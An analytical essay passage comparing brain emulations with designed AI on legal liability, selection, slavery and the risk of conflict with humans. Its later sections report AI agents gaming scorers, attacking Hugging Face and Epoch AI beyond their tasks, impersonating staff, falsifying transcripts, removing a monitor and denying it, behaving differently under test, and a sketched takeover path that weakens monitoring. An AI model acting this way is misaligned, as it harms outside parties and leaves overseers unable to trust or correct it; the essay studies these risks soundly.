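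Punishing only the thief might not deter her clan, which could create a short-lived copy to commit the crime and end her the same evening. In 1994, Hanson proposed holding all copies responsible for what any of them does. If the punishment was a fine, the copies could insure themselves against one another's crimes. He called this viable, though perhaps not the best arrangement.

If a clan of 10,000 copies is fined $1 million, each copy pays $100, including the thief, who may have stolen far more. Collective fines therefore work only if the clan can discipline its own members, which Hanson later came to expect. In *The Age of Em*, clans are legally liable for their members and regulate their behaviour to protect the clan's reputation. Hanson thinks ems would trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and that competition would favour personalities that are good at governing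 copies of themselves. Some law enforcement would become easier. A court could consult an archived copy of the defendant to find out what she knew and intended, and a police spur could search private records, report only the violations and then end.

Clan discipline would work best if the copies stayed alike. Carl Shulman, who has analysed clans as "superorganisms", describes how they might keep their members alike. A clan could test a saved version exhaustively, including in staged situations, and make every new copy from it, so that each started with the loyalties the tests had revealed. Members could also consent to deletion after a limited time, before experience changed their values. These methods might make collective liability fairer, because nobody would be held liable for the crime of a copy who had become very different from her. However, few people would tolerate a human government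 that used such methods to keep its citizens law-abiding.

Debt raises the same problem in a simpler form. A dishonest borrower could let one copy spend the money and another go bankrupt. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse everyone in a family of copies if any member had deliberately defaulted, or lend only to the family as a whole. He added that the law would have to permit this. Such a law would give up, at least for copies, the usual rule that adults answer only for their own debts.

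De novo AI already poses a version of the problem. Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that criminal law falls short when an AI causes certain kinds of harm and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. They explore making the AI itself liable, partly by analogy with corporations. Arbel and his co-authors (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court. They want it to solve two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is how to connect an AI's actions to a human owner. The "thick" problem is how to find a lasting entity with coherent goals, so that the threat of liability can influence its behaviour. Their solution to the thick problem relies on self-interest. The company would own the resources its AIs need, so those AIs would share control only with others that had the same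 goals.

An A-corp would do for de novo AI roughly what a clan does for emulations, but a clan is easier to identify because reliable records of copying show who belongs to it. Two copies of one language model may work for rival companies under opposite instructions, and it isn't obvious that they belong together for any legal purpose.

### The people who would be copied

A thousand people can represent a population fairly well if they are chosen at random, as opinion polls show, but nobody would choose at random whom to copy a billion times. Kent notes that scanning one brain and copying the result would probably cost much less than scanning many brains, so an employer would have reason to look for a few exceptional workers. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson believes that as few as several hundred people could supply all the variety of values and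 abilities the em economy needs.

He compares these people to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic medallists, and predicts that most would be workaholics. They would also tend to be religious, married, conscientious and calm, because he thinks such people are more productive. In the 1994 article he stressed values more than talent. As wages fell, the uploads who kept multiplying would be capable people who valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Someone who regarded the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a party would accept risky work that others declined, and her copies would become a larger share of the population. He also expected that raising children would rarely be worth the cost.

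For an upload, being early might matter as much as being suitable. The first uploads would have more experience and a proven record, and Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. He argued against delaying the technology partly because hardware would keep getting cheaper during the delay, which would let the first uploads multiply and speed up even faster.

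A committee would choose differently. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that the first upload would become superintelligent, and compare choosing this person to choosing a god. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They would exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Their ideal candidate sounds much less dangerous than a billionaire, but the choice would affect the later population only if somebody also controlled who was copied afterwards. Otherwise lenders and employers would decide whom to copy.

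Selection weakens part of Hanson's case. Many of his arguments start from what humans typically do, as Caplan points out on Econlib (2016), and they are less reliable if the copied people are far from typical. Hanson answers that almost all ems would still be within or near the range of human variation. That may be enough for them to use human language and contracts, but a population with almost no parents, and almost nobody who wants to work less, might still vote for laws that few humans would accept.

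Developers of de novo AI select too, by keeping the models that sell and discarding the rest. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the possibility that AI minds in general would be much like slaves and that their makers would select them for liking it. Developers of emulations can at first choose only among existing people who agree to be scanned. Engineers who train a mind from scratch have no such limit, so selection could take de novo AI further from ordinary human values, which could make it either safer or more dangerous.

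### Changing the copies

Emulations would lose that protection if employers could alter them after the scan. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raises this objection in his *Book review* of *The Age of Em*. He doubts that emulations will come first, but expects any that do come to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". They would then belong to what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated companies do business with one another and humans no longer matter as workers, investors or customers.

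Alexander's argument assumes very little understanding of the brain. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An emulation has no body to damage. Her employer could apply the simulated drug to one region of her brain and restore a saved copy if anything went wrong. Researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies. He worries most about the brain's reward system. An employer who controlled it could make a worker want only to finish her current task, a condition Alexander considers more abject than slavery.

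Hanson replies that ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, because brains are too complex. He thinks they are more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things such as sex, art or parenting. The features that support social life would last longest, because so much else depends on them.

The reply works better against redesign than against drugs. Drugs can dull a desire without anyone understanding the brain, and reduced inclinations are a large part of what Alexander fears. But Hanson is probably right that an employer would lose something by going too far. A permanently drugged copy of Marta might draft clauses all day, but she would be less useful in a negotiation and might no longer report her own mistakes. The pressure to alter emulations would therefore be weakest in jobs that depend on trust, where a copy of a particular person has its clearest advantage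 over de novo AI. In routine work, copies that were once people could be altered until they were hard to distinguish from de novo AI.

### What a copied person already has

Suppose Marta has a vote, a flat, a licence to practise law and a daughter when she is scanned to make an emulation. Scanning destroys the brain, so a court would have to decide whether she had died. If she had, her daughter would inherit the flat, and the copy, who remembers buying it, would have no home. If she had not, the copy would keep the flat, but the problem would return when a firm ran a second copy, who would also remember buying it. Hanson's contract lawyer avoids this by agreeing in advance that the original will keep everything, and any copy would remember agreeing. But the agreement works only if everyone knows which of them is the original, and after a destructive scan there may be no good way to decide.

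Contracts help even less with families. The daughter may think of one copy as her mother, or all ten thousand, or none. If the copy she visits works at 1,000 times human speed, a weekend apart lasts five and a half years for her mother.

The copy could also claim the rights of a person and argue for them as well as the original could, though it is uncertain whether she would be right. Kent compares the question to fatherhood before genetics. If a woman had several partners, people might reasonably have thought that the father was simply the man who accepted the role. The discovery of DNA then gave them another fact to consider. Kent can imagine a discovery about consciousness showing that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is not the same person. Courts would probably have to rule long before anyone made such a discovery.

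A de novo AI might argue for its rights just as fluently, but it could not point to a time when the law already recognised them. Legislators can start by giving it none and add them later if they see reason to. Emma, the generic emulation, is in a similar position, although her human-like brain might win her more sympathy. With Marta, the legislature would have to take away rights she held on the morning of the scan or find a way to share them among her copies. Her claim would also grow weaker the more an employer altered her, which would give an employer who did not want to treat her as a person another reason to alter her.

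## Why human-like minds might fight humans

An employer who altered Marta's copies and denied that they were people would give them reason to resent humans. But Caplan's main argument that human-like machines would turn on humans is based on the speed at which emulations live, so it would apply even to copies whom everyone had treated decently.

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, emulations live through years in a single day, so many of their generations pass within one human generation, and each brings a small risk of conflict with humans. Caplan expects this risk to rise as emulations develop a separate identity and social network, which happens within a few generations. Emulations vastly outnumber humans, yet humans own most of the wealth and no longer contribute to production. At 1,000 times human speed, three generations of 25 subjective years each take 27 days, so on Caplan's account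 the estrangement could begin within a month.

### Small risks over many generations

Suppose the risk of conflict in each generation is p, and one generation's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one conflict over n generations is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year holds 40 generations of 25 subjective years, and 25 calendar years hold 1,000.

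| Risk per generation | Over 1 calendar year | Over 25 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 10% |

In his longer critique on Econlib, Caplan assumes a 0.5 per cent risk of conflict per generation and calculates a risk of about 40 per cent per calendar year. The annual figure requires roughly 100 generations in a year, or emulations running at about 2,500 times human speed. At Hanson's typical speed, the annual risk would be 18 per cent. Over 25 years, conflict would be nearly certain at either speed.

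It is hard to be confident that the risk is as low as the lowest figure in the table. At 0.01 per cent per generation, emulations and humans would fight on average once in 250,000 subjective years. That is about fifty times the length of recorded history, so no historical evidence could show that two groups are that safe from each other.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered only a reasonable hope for humans and could say little about what happens after the em era. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that he hadn't asked for guarantees and wanted to know whether the argument was wrong. Caplan also reported on Econlib that, in their October 2016 debate, Hanson put the chance that ems exterminate humanity within a year of their creation at 30 per cent. Hanson commented under that post that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

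Hanson and Caplan disagree more about how bad extinction would be. On a scale from 0 to 10, Hanson rated a future that reaches the age of em at 5, and the same future at 4.9 if humans go extinct a year later. Caplan, writing on Econlib, was appalled. Hanson answered that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is as valuable as he thinks.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the risk in the others. But the same laws, clans and weapons would carry over from one generation to the next, so the risk would tend to be high in all generations or low in all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that relations are bad, with a 1 per cent risk of conflict in every generation, and a 90 per cent chance that they are good enough to remove the risk entirely. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent per generation, but the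 chance of conflict over 1,000 generations falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, because conflict is almost certain if relations are bad and impossible otherwise.

The risk per generation could also change over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each generation as the two sides learn to live together, the total risk never exceeds about 18 per cent. If it starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles every hundred generations, conflict within 25 years is almost certain.

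Caplan expects conflict to rise because emulations would grow apart from humans. Children are born without their parents' memories, but a clan of copies could keep making new workers from a saved version who remembers a human childhood and perhaps has a living daughter. That would slow the estrangement. If the clan preferred to copy more experienced versions, however, its new workers would remember their human lives only distantly.

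The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the causes of war speed up along with the emulations' minds. Some would, since resentment and conspiracy can develop as fast as people think and talk. But a clan that wants to seize a power station needs robots or human allies, whose movements don't speed up with the clan's thinking. A dispute over the annual allocation of electricity comes up once a year, however fast the two sides think. If all the risk came from yearly disputes, at 0.1 per cent each, the total over 25 years would be about 2.5 per cent.

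Peacemaking would speed up as well, at least among emulations. Their courts could get through a subjective year of hearings in nine hours. But the difference in speed would make peacemaking between emulations and humans harder. If a human minister took a week to answer a complaint from emulations, the wait would feel like nineteen years to them.

The formula doesn't refer to human psychology. De novo AI running at the same speed would go through as many subjective years, so Caplan's case against human-like minds in particular depends on whether p is higher for them.

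### Wanting the same things

One reason human-like minds might fight humans is that they would want the same things. Hanson makes this argument, though for a different purpose, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. The philosopher David Chalmers expected disaster if powerful AI had the wrong values. Hanson replied that Chalmers had given no reasons to fear robots beyond the three ordinary reasons people have to fear foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, the risk of being outbid by richer buyers, and the risk of being attacked or robbed. The risk of being outbid grows as the buyers' tastes become more similar. Someone who wants a house on the coast is more likely to be priced out by rich newcomers who also like the sea than by ones who prefer mountain views.

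Being unable to afford a sea view may be a motive for violence or expropriation, but it is not itself conflict in that sense. Emulations also might not compete with humans for many such things. In Hanson's scenario, ems spend their leisure in virtual reality, where everyone can have a sea view. They mainly need electricity, raw materials and cooling from the physical world, and de novo AI needs those too.

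Human-like wants matter more for conflict when virtual reality cannot satisfy them, such as wants for status, control of a shared government, or particular people and places. Marta's copy would want the flat and the daughter she remembers, not substitutes. A de novo AI would have no such history to base a claim on.

Some evidence suggests that similarity makes groups more likely to fight. In *War and Relatedness*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016) found that more closely related populations are more prone to international conflict with each other. They suggest two reasons. Related groups are more likely to compete for goods that only one of them can have, because their preferences are similar. Rulers also gain more from conquering people like their own, who will disagree with them less about how to govern. A 2013 version of the paper measured relatedness by genetic distance and found the same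 pattern even after accounting for geographic distance, trade and democracy.

A post on Overcoming Bias described war on this account as "sibling rivalry writ large", but left open whether the finding would survive scrutiny. A reader suggested that genetic distance may measure contact between nations better than distance on a map does. If so, related peoples may fight more just because they meet more often.

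Even if the finding is sound, it gives only limited support to Caplan. A ruler who conquers similar people wants them as subjects, so this explanation predicts subjection more than the extermination Caplan has in mind. And if similar wants cause wars, most should be among emulations, which would resemble one another more than they resemble humans and would compete directly for the same jobs and hardware.

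### Slavery and grievance

Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves, which would give them a more direct reason to fight humans. In *Slavery in the Age of Em* (2016), he argues that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, and that the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. He thinks that without a moral or legal barrier, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what each one can do. For example, a master who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine workers in ten.

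Copying would let an employer find out how much an emulation can do. The employer could run a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, see what they achieved, and demand the same of every later copy under threat of pain. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly, as evidence that terror can motivate complex work. The prospect of treating emulations this way doesn't trouble him because he doubts they would be conscious.

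Hanson reviewed some of the literature on slavery and replied in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights. Owners tended to exercise all three fully over slaves who did simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs or good opportunities for sabotage more often kept some discretion and income. He expects most em jobs to be complex, and thinks employers could get most of what they wanted by holding workers in debt.

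Hanson's history is less reliable than his economics. He says slaves were about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but in 1860 they were roughly a third of the population of the slave states. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, also objected that some of Hanson's statements are wrong and others open to dispute.

Hanson adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that, unless somebody killed people for their scans, the first emulations would come from volunteers, who would be unlikely to agree to slavery. But the need for volunteers protects the first emulations better than later copies. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved even one productive emulation, copies of it could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

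Low wages might protect emulations better. As one of Hanson's readers pointed out, they leave a slave owner little to take. An owner who paid the contract lawyer nothing would save at most the $100 a year she earns above the cost of her hardware, and the cost of guarding her would come out of that $100.

If slavery became common, it would probably raise the risk of revolt. Hanson notes that owners who worked their slaves to death faced more revolts. Unlike a de novo AI, an enslaved copy of Marta would also remember having a vote, a salary and the right to resign. Reason's reviewer thought that short-lived copies might resist deletion but would have little chance of preventing it, because their makers would give them only the energy and computing time their tasks required.

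Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, explains why emulations would be so easy to abuse. He calls a person extremely vulnerable if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it from only one other party, who can withhold it at will. Anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase her, alter her mind or secretly copy her. Chomanski compares her maker to a man who is offered a child by a genie. The genie would create the child from a frozen embryo and fit it with a device that lets the man alter its personality or kill it. The man could rightly accept if everyone in his world were perfectly just, but not if everyone were cruel. In the real world, whether he could rightly accept depends on what would stop him from abusing his power.

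Chomanski doubts that the obvious safeguards would protect emulations. Interest groups might capture any system for licensing the people who make them. Several studies have found that child protection investigations have no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Emulations could own tamper-resistant hardware, but equally imperfect people would have to enforce their ownership. He prefers to let emulations pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose their own citizenship, so that they could leave a protector who treated them badly. If a scan preserves the original person, she could sign a contract with an agency before being scanned.

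This would help emulations who had money and were free to leave. The contract lawyer could not buy much protection with $100 a year, and a slave could buy none. Emulated animals cannot sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Allowing such lawsuits for enslaved human emulations might help them more than a market would.

### Docility and revolt

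Caplan warns that human-like emulations would turn on humans, yet he says he is "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind. He explains in his Econlib critique that employers would select emulations so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat, even in the long run. According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan expects emulations to own nothing and to organise only as their masters command.

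The two statements are consistent if they describe different cases. If emulations were as human as Hanson supposes, the speed and numbers he describes would make conflict likely. Caplan's warning follows from those premises, but he thinks emulations would be less human, and so he expects peace, with humans rich and safe. His forecast depends almost entirely on the emulations being docile. If they were not, the world he describes would contain a huge population of badly treated slaves who think far faster than their masters.

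Caplan's evidence for docility is thin. Hanson found no data on docility in his reading about slavery, although buyers in the American South did pay more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which suggests that they valued at least one part of docility. Modern personality research treats docility as part of a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Hanson also says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asked Caplan to name some productive people who are.

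The argument about terror weakens Caplan's claim that selection would prevent rebellion by producing contented workers. If employers need to threaten workers with horrible pain, selection has not made those workers content to serve. Stalin's nuclear programme is also an awkward example, because Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later became the country's best-known dissident.

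Managers would be the hardest to keep docile. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post on slavery, calculated that an owner who checked on his emulations once a day would see ordinary workers only once every three or four years as they experienced them. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. The top managers might do millennia of work between checks. McCluskey expected firms under close human control to lose to firms whose managers had more discretion. If so, competition would favour emulations who were good at organising others. Keeping workers docile would not protect against a revolt led by such a manager, since they might well obey him.

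With a thousand clans, employers would have only a thousand original personalities to understand, so they could test each one thoroughly. But if they misjudged one, they might have a billion copies of it at work before they found out. The most dangerous emulations would probably fall between the kinds Caplan and Hanson describe, docile enough for humans to enslave but still human enough to resent it later.

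### Wars among emulations

A war among ems could also harm humans. Hanson hopes that shared institutions and social ties would keep ems from attacking humans, but such ties would not protect humans from the effects of a war among ems. He ranks this danger first over the longer run because ems might fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years, a reason that resembles Caplan's. He expects war to remain rare in the em era, but a war that ems regarded as a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster could still come within the first calendar year.

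Ems would also have many possible enemies. Reason's review mentions conflicts between em cities, between fast and slow ems, and between rich and poor clans. A hundred cities alone make 4,950 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-million chance of war per generation, the chance of a war somewhere would be about 0.5 per cent per generation. Caplan used the same figure, which gives an 18 per cent chance within a year. Real cities would share allies and quarrels, so their risks would not be independent, and some wars might not harm humans.

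A war could be over before most humans understood it, because ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience four years in 35 hours. Weapons would not speed up in the same way, which would put humans at a further disadvantage. If a missile took half an hour to arrive, the ems in the target city would experience three weeks in which they could negotiate or, if the network still worked, send copies of themselves elsewhere. Humans living nearby would have only half an hour to respond and could not copy themselves.

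In Hanson's scenario, most humans would live far from em cities, so a war that destroyed those cities might harm many of them mainly by wiping out their investments in the em economy. That could still be fatal to people who cannot earn wages and live on those investments. A war between rival de novo AIs could ruin human bystanders in the same way, so on this point the comparison depends on which kind of machine would go to war more often.

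Hanson expects humans to have allies among retired ems, who would run slowly, face similar dangers and want a stable civilisation. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that both groups would care greatly about what came after the em era. But caring would not give them much power. A retiree running at human speed would react as slowly as any human and could influence events mainly through the working members of her clan, if they still listened to her.

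## Whether machines without human motives would cause less conflict

Many of the motives that might set emulations against humans come with the copied brain. Marta's copy wants the flat she remembers buying, and if an employer enslaves her, she will resent it because she remembers being free. Engineers who build a mind from scratch need not give it such motives. Natural selection favoured people who sought status, took revenge and cared about their children, but it did not shape a designed machine.

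The designers of the de novo system at the law firm could make it want nothing except to draft good loan agreements as the firm instructs. It would not envy the partner's income or plan for its descendants. It would not object if the firm switched it off every Friday evening or deleted it after the last contract. Owners of human slaves had to pay for guards and often had to leave skilled workers some freedom. The firm would need to do neither, because a machine that never wanted to own itself has no grievance against its owner. If nearly all machines were like this, they would have no reason to take land, shares or public offices from humans, however numerous or fast they became. Caplan concludes in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that robot-like machines would not dominate, expropriate or exterminate their creators.

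Caplan's own calculation about speed also doesn't count against the argument, because even a tiny risk per generation adds up over many generations unless it is exactly zero. Better management of human resentment could never reduce the risk to zero, whereas designers might leave resentment out of a machine altogether.

However, Caplan's claim covers only robot-like machines, and if "robot-like" includes being obedient, the claim is close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the premise that designers can choose a machine's motives and that those motives will stay as chosen.

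Engineers shape the motives of today's AI indirectly, by rewarding a model for some kinds of behaviour, and then infer those motives from what it does. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian report of an article in Fortune, says that the AI company Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes, which let it earn the reward without doing what the task required. After being rewarded repeatedly for these shortcuts, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one exercise it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. The model had learned something broader than the shortcuts the researchers chose to reward.

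Even well-chosen motives may not last. A machine that works at a firm for six years has to learn from experience, and this could change its motives. Its owner could restore a saved version every month, but the machine would then lose the knowledge of clients that made it useful. Clans of emulations would face the same choice between experience and predictability. De novo AI's advantage over emulations is therefore much smaller in keeping good motives than in starting with them.

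### Willing servants and minds that want freedom

Some philosophers distinguish two kinds of digital mind, both with lives that can go well or badly for them. A willing servant is content to be property. It accepts that its owner may switch it off, and it wants no wages, votes or legal rights. A self-determining mind objects to being owned or switched off, and it wants those rights and control of its own life. Marta's copy would be self-determining unless somebody altered her. Engineers could build de novo AI of either kind, so this distinction is closer to Caplan's concern than the distinction between copied and designed minds.

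Some customers would want an AI that wishes to govern itself rather than a servant. A lonely person might feel that a companion who cannot leave isn't a real friend, and pay for one who can. A couple who ordered a digital child would probably want it to grow up free. Researchers who simulate voters or negotiators need simulated people with human motives. Other people might think it degrading to create a mind with no wish to govern itself. That wish could also arise by accident, since an agent that pursues a goal for months will usually do better if nobody interrupts it.

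Humans could then lose control without a fight. They might first ban cruelty towards such minds, then let them keep their earnings, then let them own companies and vote. Each step would address a reasonable complaint, and rights would be harder to take back than to grant. Once each machine had a vote, copying could soon give the machines a majority. Copying would also keep most of them poor, but they wouldn't need savings to win an election. The few that owned something scarce, such as a valuable patent, could still become very rich.

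The new majority might vote against humans' interests without being hostile or even having unfamiliar values. If a digital mind costs $2,000 a year to run and a human needs $40,000, the money that supports one human could support 20 digital minds. Voters who cared about everyone's wellbeing might decide to stop paying for new humans, much as people today might hesitate if keeping each member of some small group alive cost a trillion dollars. They might also decide to keep paying. Digital minds could feel towards humans as people feel towards their grandparents, or respect existing property rights, and in a rich enough economy the cost of supporting humans would be trivial.

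Such a change could happen without violence, expropriation or forced subjection, so humans could lose power without conflict. Emulations make this more likely than willing servants do, because emulations would ask for freedom and many people would sympathise. Willing servants would still pose some danger. A ministry could keep handing decisions to machines that wanted nothing, because they decided well, until no official understood enough to overrule them.

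### Conflict without a grievance

Conflict can begin without resentment, whenever two parties have incompatible goals or somebody specifies a task badly. Suppose a finance ministry tells a machine to eliminate late payments. The machine finds that a human who checks for fraud causes most of the delays, so it starts to route payments around her. When she tries to restore the check, it treats her as another cause of delay. It does this without any feelings about her, and a machine more devoted to carrying out its instructions would bypass her more persistently.

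Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran them as agents in an environment it believed was sealed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another began to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though they recognised that this was outside the scope of their tasks. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that some agents objected but took part anyway, while a few refused.

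METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, rather than to steal answers, which they had already found a way to produce. They expected the scorer to reject improperly obtained answers and were looking for a way past it. According to ITWeb, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

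The tasks explain much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or cheated and got caught. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

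A small calculation shows why it matters. Let success score 1 and failure 0, and let c be the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. An honest admission scores 0, while cheating scores c on average, so an agent that cares only about its score should cheat however small c is. If detected cheating costs a penalty k, the average score from cheating becomes:

c − (1 − c)k

Cheating is then worthwhile only if k is less than c ÷ (1 − c). If one cheat in five goes unnoticed, any penalty above a quarter of a point removes the incentive. If four in five go unnoticed, the penalty has to exceed four points. A frightened human would face the same incentives. Caplan imagined employers threatening emulations with horrible pain if they produced too little, and those emulations would have just as little to lose by cheating.

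Hugging Face's investigators interpret the motive differently. They believe the attacker guessed that the platform might hold reference solutions and went looking for them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They worked from a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. METR had better evidence of motive, because its roughly 1,300 transcripts included the agents' reasoning. But that evidence is still imperfect. METR's researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, some of the activity was missing from their data, and the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. On either interpretation, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI likewise calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve" it. Nobody has reported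 that the agents resented humans or wanted freedom.

That doesn't make them as robot-like as Caplan's argument requires. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account of her personal view, that agents would risk failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and that they pressed one another to make such sacrifices "in a very human way" (Cotra, 2026). This may be another human tendency that language models pick up from human writing. It could also have been a sensible way to pursue a shared goal, although Cotra reports that the agents often helped when it did nothing for their own tasks. Loyalty among copies was one reason a revolt by emulations seemed possible, and something like it appeared within days among these agents, which nobody had designed to cooperate.

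Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), from a Polish technology site, describes a later case in which the firm Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began trying to get into the systems of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Some impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on a different developer's model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. Trajectory Labs suspended its security tests on 2 November. The agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, but they were also following their instructions not to stop, so less obedient agents might have caused less trouble.

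Reports of such behaviour are now common. Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?*, an opinion column from November, cites a British observatory's count of more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026 in which AI ignored instructions, bypassed safeguards or acted against its users' wishes. The columnist argues that companies train agents to be persistent and resourceful, and should not be surprised when they behave that way. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although no court has tested the claim. The July case was therefore not a freak event. But nobody can calculate a rate from these counts, or compare them with how often human employees break rules, without knowing how many tasks AI agents completed without incident.

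The July case can refute the claim that a machine must have human grievances before it will attack anyone, but it is much weaker evidence of how a whole society of machines would behave. The agents spent a few days on a narrow set of tasks, many of them impossible, with some safeguards off. ITWeb notes that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. They had no property to defend and no reputation to lose, and they could not sue or vote. Machines with such interests might be more careful, or might have more to fight over. There was also no comparison group, since nobody can give an emulation the same tasks.

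Cotra goes further and considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorised operation running secretly inside an AI company. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until governments depended on systems that the agents controlled. Some readers asked how the later steps would work. The first step follows fairly naturally from what the agents did in July, but the rest depends on humans continuing to hand over power to systems they have failed to monitor, and we cannot learn from the incident whether they will.

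### Familiar motives and tested ones

Advocates of emulation can reply that people understand the motives they would be copying. Humans have centuries of experience with ambition, greed and loyalty, and have built institutions around them. Banks, for example, require two signatures because a clerk acting alone might steal. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because of a check that nobody was carrying out, and few security officers would have thought to guard against that motive.

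In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, a generic emulation, some people expect her to be safe because humanity has mostly taught human brains human values without catastrophe. A small group of safety researchers warns that emulations could threaten humanity as humans once threatened other hominid species.

The evidence about human motives comes from people who grew up among other people, had one body each and eventually died. None of them could make 10,000 copies of themselves or do a year's thinking overnight. The evidence also includes how rulers, slave owners and secret policemen have behaved when nobody could stop them. Someone who takes it seriously may trust an emulation as a colleague but not with control of an army. Familiar motives make an emulation's misconduct easier to predict, but they also give reason to expect that some emulations would abuse unchecked power.

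Designers of de novo AI can offer test results in place of historical experience. If a machine faces the same kind of temptation n times, independently, and never gives in, a common statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate is probably below 0.01 per cent, which is lower than any historical record could establish. But a million copies that each met the temptation once a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

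The result also holds only for situations like those in the tests, and only if the machine behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The Mint column cites research in which AI changed its behaviour when it detected a test. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring feature after being told to leave it alone, then denied it, although it had acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the feature was gone. A test that relied on the model's answer would have wrongly recorded that it followed the instruction.

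Testing does not clearly favour de novo AI, since a clan could put a saved emulation through the same 30,000 trials, and its testers would know from ordinary life which temptations to try. De novo AI keeps one advantage, because its designers can try to remove a motive that makes it fail the tests without damaging a person who already had that motive, though whether the removal is harmless depends on what the machine is.

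### The wrong of making a mind compliant

Bradley and Saad think that making an AI safe could wrong it in at least ten ways if it has interests of its own. Its makers might create it merely for use, destroy its failed versions, make it suffer, deceive it, brainwash it, spy on it, exploit it, confine it, stunt its abilities, or deny it any say in the rules it lives under. Bradley and Saad apply all ten charges to Emma and to "Antony", an imaginary descendant of today's language models who perceives, remembers and learns. They add that anyone who answered all ten would still have to rule out others. They do not claim that safe and ethical development is impossible.

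Deception and brainwashing affect compliance most directly. Emma's makers need to know what she would do if she were free, so they repeatedly convince her that she has escaped and give her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI, they delete the belief. They also give her an aversion to thinking about her own values. Shaping her goals alone takes about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. A company that gave up these methods to treat her better would know less about what she wanted, so the same procedures are partly responsible for both the safety of the result and the wrong done to her.

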